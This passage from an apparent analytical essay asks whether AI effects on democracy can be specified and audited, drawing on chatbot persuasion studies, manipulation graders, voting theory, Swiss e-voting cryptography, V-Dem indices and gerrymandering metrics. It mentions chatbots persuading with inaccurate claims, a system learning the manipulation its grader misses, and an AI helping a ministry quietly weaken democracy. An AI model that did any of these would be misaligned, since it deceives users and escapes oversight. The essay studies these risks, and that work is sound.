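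The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote the Science and Nature papers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and some of the extra ones are wrong. If so, requiring every claim to be true would probably leave models most of their persuasive power.

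Users are unlikely to notice the errors. In the comparison with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore can't measure deception by user complaints and has to check the claims.

### From averages to single conversations

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 and the rest did not move. An average of zero could result from equal movements left and right. Researchers can look for such patterns in subgroups, but they have to know which subgroups to compare.

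In the policy results from the Google DeepMind study, the average effect reveals little about the AI's effect on any one person. The goal-only model tried to win over 508 people from the other side, and 232 changed sides. Judging by the group that read the cards instead, about 160 of the 508 would have changed sides if they had read them. So at least 72 of the 232, or 31 percent, would not have changed sides with the cards. That could be true of all 232, if the 160 whom the cards would have won over were all among those the AI failed to convince.

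The probability that the AI made the difference for any one of the 232 is therefore between 31 and 100 percent. A larger sample would hardly narrow this range, for the same reason as with the neutral and partisan posts. The definition of changing sides is also somewhat arbitrary, because it counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 5 to 45.

### From a changed opinion to its cause

Even if an auditor knew that a conversation had changed someone's mind, they could not tell from the change alone how it happened. In the comparison with human persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When restricted to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human debaters.

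Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations. Each extra claim may add some weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases people are responding to reasons, but in the third they are using a shortcut, and a system that deliberately exploits that shortcut comes close to manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations from their data, because all three could produce the same ratings before and after.

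How long a persuasive effect lasts is a weak clue to whether it came from manipulation, because opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster. After five to ten months, 14 percent of AI's original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect, so there is no sign that AI's effects were shallower. But both remaining effects were small, and a fear instilled through manipulation might also last for years.

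We also can't tell whether influence is manipulative by checking whether people know about it. Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it shifted their views anyway. Even so, they could have missed a false claim or a one-sided choice of facts.

### What the measurements can support

Experiments can check some limits on average effects. For example, a specification could require that talking to an assistant about a candidate moves voting intentions by less than 2 points on average, compared with talking about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders and estimated AI's advantage to within about 1.5 points either way. Cutting that margin to a tenth of its size would take roughly 100 times as many conversations. Each test result would apply only to the model, instructions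 and population tested, and the limit would restrict honest persuasion as much as manipulation.

Limits on rare events take far more data to check than limits on common ones. Even experts who could recognise manipulation without error would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, and find no manipulation in any of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. ARIA's limit is much stricter because it applies to the combined risk to everybody. If an assistant holds 100 million conversations, the risk in each would have to be about one in a trillion, and testing that directly would take about 3 trillion conversations without a violation.

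Only an automatic grader could read that many conversations, and graders make mistakes. On clear examples, the grader in the Google DeepMind study agreed with experts 94.8 percent of the time and caught 93.8 percent of the manipulative responses. On a set of harder cases, it agreed with lay raters only 57.3 percent of the time. The raters may have been partly at fault, since on a small sample of these cases experts agreed slightly with the grader (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no more than chance with the raters (−0.046). Borderline cases may also have no right answer, and without one the grader's error rate can't be measured.

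Suppose a grader catches 94 percent of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 is manipulative, the grader flags 940 manipulative messages and 19,980 harmless ones in every million, so fewer than 5 percent of the flagged messages are manipulative. An auditor who knows both error rates can still work backwards from the total number of flags to the true rate of one in 1,000. But if the false alarm rate is 1.9 percent and the auditor believes it is 2 percent, the estimate will be far too low. Training a system to avoid the grader's flags would also change the error rates, since the system could learn the kinds of manipulation that the grader misses.

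A flag is therefore weak evidence that a particular message is manipulative, but a gatekeeper can tolerate false alarms. In this example, it would stop about 21,000 messages in a million and let through 60 manipulative ones. That would meet a limit of one manipulative message in 10,000, but it would not limit the chance that anyone is manipulated to one in 10,000.

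## Properties of elections that have been specified and proved

An auditor can see ballots and the result, but can't see whether a voter was manipulated. Economists and cryptographers have defined exactly when a voting rule rewards honesty, when a ballot is secret and when a count is correct. For some of these properties, they have also proved which systems have them.

### Voting rules that reward honesty

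A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. It is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Let f be the rule, Rᵢ the true ranking of voter i, Rᵢ′ any other ranking and R₋ᵢ the rankings that everyone else submits. Then f is strategy-proof if, for every voter and all possible rankings,

f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) ≽ᵢ f(Rᵢ′, R₋ᵢ)

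where ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good for voter i as". Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, also calls such a rule non-manipulable.

Most familiar rules fail this test. Suppose nine people vote, the candidate with the most first choices wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Four people put A first and four put B first. The ninth, Dora, prefers C to B and B to A. If she votes honestly, A wins on the tie-break. If she puts B first, B wins five to four, an outcome she prefers to A.

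Instant-runoff voting would solve Dora's problem. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, so C drops out and Dora's honest ballot counts for B. But the same rule rewards dishonesty in other elections, such as this one with 12 voters:

| True ranking | Voters | First choices if all are honest | First choices if one A supporter puts B first |
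|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 4 | A: 4 | A: 3 |
| B, then C, then A | 3 | B: 3 | B: 4 |
| C, then B, then A | 5 | C: 5 | C: 5 |
| **Result** | | B drops out; C beats A by 8 to 4 | A drops out; B beats C by 7 to 5 |

The dishonest voter gets B instead of C, the candidate they like least.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always decides the winner. A specification could precisely require a strategy-proof rule without a dictator under these conditions, but no voting rule could satisfy it.

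The theorem doesn't apply when its assumptions fail. A rule that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but a candidate with 1 percent of the votes would have a 1 percent chance of winning. Honesty can also be safe when voters' preferences follow a simple pattern. If five people want tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and each prefers rates closer to their own, they can adopt the middle proposal of 30. The person who wants 40 can't raise the result by asking for 90, because the middle proposal would still be 30.

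Researchers have checked some results of this kind by machine. Arrow's theorem, a closely related result, covers rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Only a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options solely by how voters compare those two. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), Tobias Nipkow formalised one printed proof of the theorem in about 350 lines for the proof checker Isabelle. He could not formalise another printed proof as it stood because he found two gaps in its central lemma.

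*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) shows that no voting method meets a certain set of conditions. It uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, and includes a machine-checked proof that the formula correctly encodes the required kind of voting method.

In this field, "manipulation" means that a voter misreports their own ranking, and the theory takes the true rankings as given. If a chatbot frightens someone into preferring B, B is at the top of their true ranking, and a ballot for B is honest. A strategy-proof rule therefore does not protect against the kind of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues or the EU's AI Act describe.

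### Secrecy, verifiability and coercion

A voting system also has to collect the ballots and count them. Cryptographers usually define ballot secrecy by comparing two runs of an election. In one, Alice votes yes and Bob votes no, and in the other they swap. The ballot is secret if an attacker who sees all the public information and network traffic can't tell which run took place:

View(Alice: yes, Bob: no) ≈ View(Alice: no, Bob: yes)

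The definition swaps two votes because changing only Alice's vote would change the published total, which any attacker could see. It also requires at least two honest voters, because an attacker who knows everyone else's vote can work out Alice's from the total, however good the encryption is.

The comparison can expose attacks that are easy to overlook. Suppose a third voter, Mallory, can copy Alice's encrypted ballot and cast it as his own without being able to read it. The first run then ends with two yes votes and one no, and the second with one yes and two noes. The totals reveal how Alice voted, so the system fails the test. Switzerland's rules for internet voting require protection against voters who reuse someone else's encrypted vote.

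Individual verifiability means that each voter can check that the system recorded their vote as they intended. Universal verifiability means that auditors, or in some systems anyone, can check that the result matches the recorded votes. Suppose the system publishes a result r with a proof π (pi), and B is the list of recorded votes. Universal verifiability requires that, except with a tiny probability,

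if Verify(B, r, π) = accept, then r = Count(B)

A voter who can prove how they voted can sell their vote or be forced to reveal it. In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson therefore proposed a stricter property called coercion resistance. A coercer may order a voter to choose a candidate, stay at home or hand over their voting credentials. The system resists coercion if the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed, beyond what the published totals reveal. In the 2005 design, a voter can give the coercer a fake credential that appears to work and still vote with the real one, provided they have a moment alone to do so. The system later discards the coercer's ballot without revealing which ballots it discarded.

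### The Swiss requirements

Switzerland has made some of these properties a legal condition for internet voting. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* requires that any manipulation that falsifies the result can be detected while secrecy is preserved. Its annex requires two formal proofs that the system's cryptographic protocol meets its requirements. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and covers every way an attacker could combine messages. A cryptographic proof shows that an attacker has a negligible chance of breaking the protocol unless they can solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard.

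Voters receive a sheet by post with a code for each possible answer. When a voter enters an answer on their phone, it displays a code, which they check against the sheet. If malware changes a yes to a no, it has to guess the code for yes to hide the change. The annex limits its chance of success to 0.1 percent, so there must be at least 1,000 possible codes. For the count, the annex allows an attacker who shifts the result by 0.1 percent at most a 1 percent chance of fooling the auditors.

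The annex also contains something close to a world model. In it, the attacker controls the voters' phones, the servers that relay messages and any three of the four "control components", the computers that help to register and decrypt the votes. The proofs must hold whichever three the attacker controls, which is an example of nondeterminism, but they assume that the fourth follows the protocol. The voter's own check also relies on the canton having generated and printed the codes correctly. In its explanatory report, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), the Swiss Federal Chancellery accepts that the check means little or nothing to a voter who doubts these conditions.

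This model represents people mainly as users who enter a choice and compare a code. Even that is optimistic, because the check works only if voters do it and report mismatches. If one voter in ten does so, an attacker who changes a single vote has about a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, while one who changes 50 votes has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰). The Swiss Federal Chancellery suggests that researchers study how many voters check.

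The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Audit concept v1.6* (2025) lists verifiability, secrecy and authentication as the protocol's goals, but not coercion resistance. The annex does not require secrecy against someone who controls the voter or their phone, so the specification does not cover a man who stands over his wife while she votes.

### A proof of a false count

An earlier version of the ordinance defined both kinds of verifiability. In 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, was seeking certification for a new system, built by the technology company Scytl, that was supposed to provide both. Swiss Post made the source code available to researchers.

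The system separated votes from voters with a mixnet, a chain of servers that each shuffle and re-encrypt the votes. Each server must prove that its output contains the same votes as its input, without revealing the new order. To do this, it first commits to certain secret numbers, as if sealing them in envelopes. In its simplest form, a commitment to a number m is

c = gᵐhʳ

where g and h are public and r is random. This works as long as nobody knows the number x for which h = gˣ. Anyone who does know x can rewrite the commitment as c = gᵐ⁺ˣʳ and look for another pair of numbers with the same exponent. If x is 3, then m = 2 and r = 5 give an exponent of 17, but so do m = 5 and r = 4. The person can therefore seal a 2 in the envelope and later take out a 5.

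Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that the Swiss system's commitments had a trapdoor of this kind. An authority that knew the secret values could change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed verification. To demonstrate this, Lewis and colleagues published files in which the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 went into the mixnet and 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out. The system's own verifier accepted the proof, so in the notation above, Verify returned "accept" although r was not Count(B).

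They then found a second flaw, in the proofs that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. The prover in such a proof must answer a random challenge it could not predict. Systems without a live questioner compute the challenge from the statement being proved and the prover's earlier messages. If the computation leaves out part of the statement, the prover can compute the challenge first and then choose that part to fit it. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, explained that a cheating server could use this flaw to turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count. A peer-reviewed paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, also reported failures of individual verifiability and traced the problems to mistakes in implementing cryptographic components.

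The fault was in the software, which did not ensure that nobody knew the trapdoor, as the mathematics of shuffle proofs assumes. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, earlier evaluations and certifications had missed significant flaws that came to light once outsiders could read the code.

### What changed afterwards

Swiss Post withdrew the system then in use, which offered only individual verifiability, and concentrated on repairing the new one. The canton of Geneva closed its own system the same year, so Switzerland had no internet voting from mid-2019.

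The revised rules took effect in July 2022. The Chancellery now commissions most examinations itself. Previously, the cantons or the system's operator paid for certification. The code, the documentation and the examiners' reports must be public, and outsiders who find flaws must be eligible for rewards. Only systems with both kinds of verifiability qualify. At most 30 percent of a canton's voters and 10 percent of the national electorate may vote online, not counting citizens abroad and people with disabilities who cannot otherwise vote alone in secret. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau received licences for trials from 2023, and Graubünden received one later.

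The examiners still find mistakes in the formal models. Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider (2025), in *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System*, confirmed that the automatic verifier returned the expected result for every file, but found that a modelled step that should check whether a ballot's cryptographic proof is valid always returned "true", as it had in the previous year's models. The models also assign the election's initial data without representing how the system generates it.

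Radomirović and colleagues call the faulty check a minor issue. By their description, it makes the model accept ballots that the real system would reject, so it is more likely to cause false alarms than to hide an attack. Still, the verifier could not detect that the model differed from the system, and people found the difference only by reading both.

### The system in 2026

On 8 March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes. The code to open the electronic ballot box was on three USB sticks, and none of them worked, Swissinfo's *E-Voting-Debakel in Basel* reports. The Chancellery said the uncounted votes could not have changed the clear national results, but the voters' political rights had been violated, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026). Prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected electoral fraud.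 The canton had planned to open internet voting to 30 percent of its voters that summer, but it suspended its trial until the end of the year.

As far as anyone has reported, the cryptographic protocol worked. The Chancellery attributed the failure to the way the canton had handled the USB sticks. Verifiability guarantees that people can detect a false result, but not that officials can count the votes, and everyone in Basel already knew that votes were missing. Secrecy makes counting harder, because the precautions that protect a key from theft also make it easier to lose. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* mentions that an association of cryptologists had to cancel an internal election a few months earlier after losing its key.

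The other three cantons received permission to use the system for the June vote after reviewing their procedures and adding safeguards such as extra types of storage media and stricter checklists, according to PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026). Hackers reported six flaws in that summer's public test and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that none was critical but one was high-risk. The telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the system from 2028, according to Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026).

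### Checking the record of a deliberation

Some democratic procedures outside elections also leave records that a program can check. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a system in which hundreds or thousands of people discuss a policy online and a language model drafts statements on their behalf. Drawing on guaranteed safe AI, the proposal lists four properties that software could verify from the logs:

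- Every minority viewpoint reaches a minimum level of coverage in the statement.
- Every participant who challenges the statement gets a response by a deadline.
- Every clause has at least one contribution as its source, with a confidence above 0.5.
- The total "erasure" of important criticisms stays below an agreed limit.

To measure coverage, the software converts each contribution and each clause of the draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar contributions into clusters. A cluster's coverage is the highest similarity between any of its contributions and any clause. In a worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design", but their cluster's coverage is only 0.52, below the suggested warning level of 0.7. One of the 12 objects that the draft leaves out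 wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system then offers three new wordings, and the participant picks one.

Erasure multiplies the importance of each criticism by how far the statement is from mentioning it, then adds up the results. A criticism with an importance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.52 would contribute 0.85 × 0.48, or about 0.41.

The response deadline is easy to check directly, although a prompt reply can still be useless. Coverage is measured by a similarity score, which is only a proxy. The score may rate "The city should buy wheelchair-accessible buses" and "the city should not buy wheelchair-accessible buses" as close because they share a subject and most of their words, so a statement that rejected the minority's demand could pass as covering it. Zaghouani wants researchers to calibrate the thresholds against human judgements and warns that organisers could game the measures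 to simulate inclusion. Nobody has yet tested the full framework in a real deliberation.

### Before the ballot and after the count

These procedures can be specified largely because people designed them with defined inputs and outputs. A ballot offers a fixed list of options. A server in the Swiss model either follows its program or does whatever the attacker wants, and the proof covers both cases. Scoring a country's democracy as a whole, or judging a map of its electoral districts, is a separate problem.

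The properties also take the voters' opinions as inputs. Suppose an AI assistant falsely tells 300 people that a candidate will abolish their pensions. They all switch to her opponent, who wins by 200 votes. Their ballots are sincere and secret, the system records them as cast, and the count is correct. Every property holds, just as it would if the 300 had switched after reading an accurate report. Swiss officials deliberately left this kind of deception out of the risk assessment. The assessment has to consider attackers who change a canton's instructions so that voters skip the code check, but the Swiss Federal Chancellery says the assessment is not meant to address false information on social networks.

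A correct count also can't make the loser accept it. Universal verifiability gives a losing candidate evidence that her own experts can recheck. But most of her supporters can't follow a shuffle proof, and in the 2019 system a proof could pass verification even when the count was false. After the Basel failure, the Green politician Balthasar Glättli said that everything has to run flawlessly for people to accept a result, Swissinfo reported. A specification could include the condition "the loser concedes", and anyone could check from the news whether it was met, but no voting protocol can guarantee it.

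## What it would mean to preserve democratic institutions

In most democracies, conceding an election is a practice that no law requires. People who want to preserve democratic institutions usually want to keep such practices, along with the written rules and outcomes such as real competition for office. A specification writer has to decide which of these to protect, because an AI system could leave the rules intact while damaging the practices and outcomes.

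Written rules are the easiest to specify. A program can compare two versions of a constitution and list the differences. But the text can stay the same while the practices around it change. Until 1940 no American president had won a third term, although no law forbade it. Franklin Roosevelt then won a third and a fourth, and the two-term limit became law only in 1951. A specification written in 1939 to protect only the text of the constitution would not have covered this change.

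Outcomes are harder to fake than rules, but they depend on more than institutions. Little and Meng report in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that governing parties almost never lost elections in the early nineteenth century and lost about a third of them in the 2000s. A specification could require that governments sometimes lose, but a democracy might go decades without meeting that requirement. In Botswana, one party governed for nearly six decades until voters removed it in 2024, yet *Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, Altman and colleagues, classifies the country as having been a democracy for over 50 years. Its voters may have preferred the party that kept winning.

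### Preserving and freezing

Swiss women gained the right to vote in national elections in 1971. An AI system that had preserved Swiss institutions exactly as they stood in 1970 would have kept women from voting in them. Democracies regularly change their own institutions, so a rule against helping to change them would prohibit taking part in a normal democratic process.

One alternative is to protect the procedure for making changes and allow any change made through it. But a government can entrench itself lawfully. Hungary's governing party adopted a new constitution in 2011 with the two-thirds majority that the old one required, and V-Dem, the research project behind the *Democracy Report*, now classes the country as an electoral autocracy. Germany's constitution takes a middle course. Parliament can amend most of it, but not a few basic principles, including democracy itself. Germany's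 constitutional court then has to decide the hard question of which amendments touch those principles.

Little and Meng quote a standard definition by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who describes democratic backsliding as the state weakening or removing political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. The word "sustain" distinguishes backsliding from ordinary reform. Applying the definition requires a way to tell whether a country has become less democratic.

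### How V-Dem measures democracy

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, publishes the most detailed data. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines five components, which also run from 0 to 1. They are elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E). The codebook from V-Dem gives the formula:

D = ½ × (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

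The index is a compromise between two views of democracy. Its first half is a product, so one very weak component pulls it down however strong the others are. Its second half is a weighted average, in which a strong component can make up for a weak one.

Suppose a country scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.9 for the other three components, which gives it an index of about 0.83. If its score for freedom of expression falls by 0.094, the index falls by 0.05. In a country that scores 0.5 on those three components, the freedom of expression score has to fall by 0.2 to lower the index by the same amount. A limit on the fall in the index would therefore allow about twice as much damage to free expression in the less democratic country.

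Some of the data are facts, such as who may legally vote. For most indicators, V-Dem asks experts, because an outsider can look up whether a parliament has the right to investigate ministers but not whether it does. V-Dem typically collects five ratings for each country and year. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly they use the scale, partly from their ratings of imaginary countries that other experts have also rated. The model produces a best estimate and an interval that, according to the model, has a 68 percent chance of containing the true value.

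The United States scored 0.84 in 2024 and 0.74 in 2025, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.79 for the later year. V-Dem reports that only 163 of the country-years in its data, or 0.64 percent, show a larger one-year fall. On the liberal democracy index, which adds courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive, the country fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Experts rate matters such as electoral fraud only in election years, so the 2025 scores for those matters still rely on the 2024 election. An index can therefore lag behind events by a year or more.

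### The dispute over objective indicators

Little and Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic, because most of the evidence for a decline comes from expert judgement. They looked for trends in measures that require little judgement. Governing parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares in presidential and similar elections have, if anything, fallen. Leaders evade term limits no more often than before. More journalists are jailed than in the early 2000s, but fewer are killed for their work.

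They give two possible explanations for the gap between these facts and the expert scores. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that don't show up in objective data, or experts may have become more pessimistic after reading so much about backsliding. V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time, so it would not remove a shift that affected everyone. Experts also disagree a good deal. When several answer the same question, the standard deviation of their answers is usually 20 to 25 percent of the scale.

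V-Dem's researchers reply that the answer depends heavily on how one defines and measures democracy. Elections can remain competitive while a government censors the press. The United States fits this pattern, since its scores for conducting elections barely moved in 2025. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to settle the matter by predicting the expert scores from observable facts alone. They found at most a modest global decline, which began later than some of the original indices suggest. The research consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) advises choosing a measure to suit the question, because subjective measures are more open to bias and objective ones can miss important forms of erosion.

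People who accept the same scores can describe them very differently. The average country's liberal democracy score has fallen 10 percent from its peak in 2012. Nord and colleagues report that the fall is 30 percent, from a peak in 2003, when countries are weighted by population. V-Dem's steering committee stresses instead that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Anyone writing a specification for an assistant with users in many countries would also have to decide whether harm to India's democracy counts for more than harm to Iceland's.

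People can still recognise some backsliding. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a later reply to their critics, Little and Meng (2024) write that everyone in the debate agrees it is happening in at least some countries. They disagree about small changes in averages, and a specification with a tight limit depends on such changes.

### District maps and the efficiency gap

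People might agree more easily on a formula for one narrow democratic ideal. In the United States, the party that controls a state legislature often draws the electoral districts, and it can draw them to win more seats with the same votes. In 2015 Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee proposed the efficiency gap to measure this. It counts "wasted" votes, meaning all votes for a losing candidate and all votes for a winner beyond the half needed to win. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by the total number of votes.

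Suppose 500 people vote in five districts of 100, and the two parties get 250 votes each.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | B | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | 250 | 250 | A wins 4 of 5 | 50 | 200 |

The gap is (200 − 50)/500, or 30 percent in favour of A. Stephanopoulos and McGhee suggested that courts should treat a gap of 8 percent or more in a state legislative map as suspect. When turnout is equal everywhere, there is a shortcut. If a party wins a share V of the votes and a share S of the seats, the gap in its favour is

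(S − ½) − 2 × (V − ½)

The shortcut also makes some odd results easy to see. A party that wins 60 percent of the votes and 60 percent of the seats has a gap of −10 percent, so the measure counts a proportional result as unfair to the larger party. A small shift in votes can also change the gap dramatically. If A has 52 percent support in every district, it wins all five seats and the gap is 46 percent in its favour. If three voters in every hundred then switch to B, with the district boundaries unchanged, A wins no seats and the gap is 48 percent against it.

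In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. One of the maps in the case was North Carolina's. Republicans had won 10 of the state's 13 seats in 2016 with about 53 percent of the vote, an efficiency gap of roughly 21 percent by the shortcut formula. A legislator in charge of the map had openly said it was meant to produce that result.

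The majority's concern was how to define fairness, not a shortage of formulas. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a fair map might be one with many competitive districts, one that gives each party its proportional share of "safe" seats, or one that follows traditional boundaries. These aims conflict, and he found no basis in the Constitution for choosing among them. A court that chose one would still have to decide how much unfairness is too much.

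Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought that courts could avoid choosing an ideal by using the state's own criteria as the baseline. An expert had programmed a computer to draw 3,000 maps that followed North Carolina's criteria except for partisan advantage. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77 percent would have elected three or four more. The comparison is good evidence that the real map was extreme, and it doesn't require agreement on a perfect map. But, as the majority replied, it doesn't settle where to draw the line in milder cases.

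A legislature or electorate can draw that line by law. In 2018, Missouri's voters put a version of the efficiency gap into the state constitution and required it to be as close to zero as practicable. Two years later, before anyone had drawn a map under the rule, they narrowly approved the legislature's proposed replacement, which allows a gap of up to 15 percent. Missouri's experience shows that a democratic ideal can become a formula with legal force, and that the people it constrains can quickly get it loosened.

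### A candidate specification

The same approach could be tried on democracy as a whole. Take a large deployment of an AI system in one country, and require that the probability of its lowering the electoral democracy index by more than 0.05 within five years is at most 0.01. In the notation of ARIA's injury formula, with the index D in place of a predicate about persons, this becomes

P( ∃t ≤ 5 : Dₜ(W(None, ω)) − Dₜ(W(AI, ω)) > 0.05 ) ≤ 0.01

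Here Dₜ is the index t years after deployment, None means that nobody deploys the system, and ω again stands for everything the modeller does not know. The statement is exact, and it doesn't freeze institutions, because it allows any improvement and any change that leaves the index the same. The threshold is strict but not absurd. Nord and colleagues count a change of 0.05 over ten years in a component of democracy as substantial if the intervals don't overlap. For the whole index, however, they count a change as an episode of democratisation or autocratisation only when it adds up to more than 0.1.

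**Abolishing an upper house.** Suppose the AI system helps a government draft and pass a lawful bill that abolishes the upper house of parliament. Denmark abolished its upper house in 1953 and Sweden in 1970, and both countries' liberal democracy scores are now among the three highest. New Zealand abolished its upper house in 1950, after the government appointed extra members to vote for abolition. Peru lost its upper house after President Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support in 1992.

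V-Dem's formula counts the upper house only if it helps to appoint the chief executive. If it doesn't, abolishing it has no direct effect on the index. If it does and all its members are appointed, abolishing it can raise the elected officials score from 0.5 to 1. In the country that otherwise scores 0.83, this raises the whole index by 0.21, the same amount as giving women the vote, because V-Dem scores male-only suffrage at 0.5. The specification therefore permits the lawful abolition, which seems right, but it would also permit abolishing an appointed chamber that had been the last check on a president's allies in the lower house. The danger would show up in the index only later, through censorship or unfair elections.

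**Court-packing.** *Comparative court-packing* (Kosar and Sipulova, 2023) describes how Argentina's President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, which gave him four seats to fill at once. The number of judges is easy to check, but courts sometimes need more judges to handle more cases, so V-Dem asks its experts whether an increase was "politically motivated". In the structure that V-Dem (2026) published for its latest data, none of its five main democracy indices uses the answer, and the electoral index contains no indicators about judges. An AI system that helped to pack a court would pass the test unless the world model predicted that the new judges would damage elections or free speech within five years.

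Switching to the liberal index would help, since it includes the independence of the courts. But people disagree about whether court-packing can protect democracy. Zschirnt notes in *Packing State Supreme Courts* that the size of the US Supreme Court has not changed since 1869, although some states have enlarged theirs. The UnPopulist's *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America's Authoritarian Drift* notes that Congress shrank the Court in 1866 to stop President Andrew Johnson from appointing judges who would undo the settlement of the Civil War. Daly (2022), in *“Good” Court-Packing?*, examines the paradox of breaking a norm to repair a democracy. McCarthy and Goral (2026), in *The Wrong Way to Win*, call court-packing a shortcut that leads nowhere good. They and The UnPopulist would agree on how many judges a bill adds, but their disagreement is partly about what the court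 and later governments would do with and without the bill. The specification takes its forecast of this from whoever built the world model.

Suppose a ministry gives an AI system a thousand tasks. The system drafts tender rules that happen to move state advertising away from a newspaper that criticises the government, picks out an opposition charity's tax returns for audit, and writes job descriptions that suit party members. Every task is legal, and honest ministries also write tender rules and audit charities. If each task lowers the index by 0.0001, a gatekeeper that checks them one at a time will approve them all, although together they lower it by 0.1, twice the limit.

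The candidate specification handles this correctly when a single deployment performs all the tasks, because it applies to the deployment as a whole. But if the ministry divides the tasks equally among ten companies' systems, each lowers the index by only 0.01 and passes. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele described a similar problem in Hungary, where the government defended each new law by pointing to a similar one in another European democracy. Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate", assembled from parts that had worked well enough elsewhere, and argued that checklists of good governance can't detect it.

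### Measurement error, attribution and the baseline

Measurement error need not matter much within the formula, because the same ω can give both courses of events the same experts with the same quirks, so their errors largely cancel. An auditor, however, has only one published score for each year. V-Dem's 2025 interval for the United States has a half-width of 0.05, as large as the limit. If two scores five years apart each have an error of that size, and the errors are independent, a country where nothing has changed has about a 24 percent chance of appearing to fall by more than 0.05. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, V-Dem would need intervals less than a third as wide. Errors in nearby years are probably related, which would reduce the problem. But V-Dem also warns that scores can shift when experts leave, and it recalculates its whole data set every year, so a system could pass in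 one release and fail in the next.

Attributing a change in the index to AI is even harder. The American index fell by 0.10 in 2025 while AI use was growing, but we can't observe what would have happened without that growth. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because the same few assistants are used almost everywhere. Even if an auditor could see the effect in each country, they would need about 300 independent five-year trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent, and V-Dem covers only 179 countries.

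Someone then has to define "without it." If the ministry could have bought the same help from a competitor, each company can argue that its own system made no difference, as with the two assistants that gave a voter the same wrong polling date. If the baseline is a world with no AI at all, the first company to deploy anything is responsible for the whole industry's effects. Using the country's present score as the baseline would avoid these arguments, but a system would then be blamed for a decline already under way, and one that halted a recovery would be excused. Poland's liberal democracy score, for example, has risen by 0.228 since 2022 and is still below its 2015 level. A system that had prevented this rise would have left the score at its 2022 level, so measuring against that level would have shown no harm.

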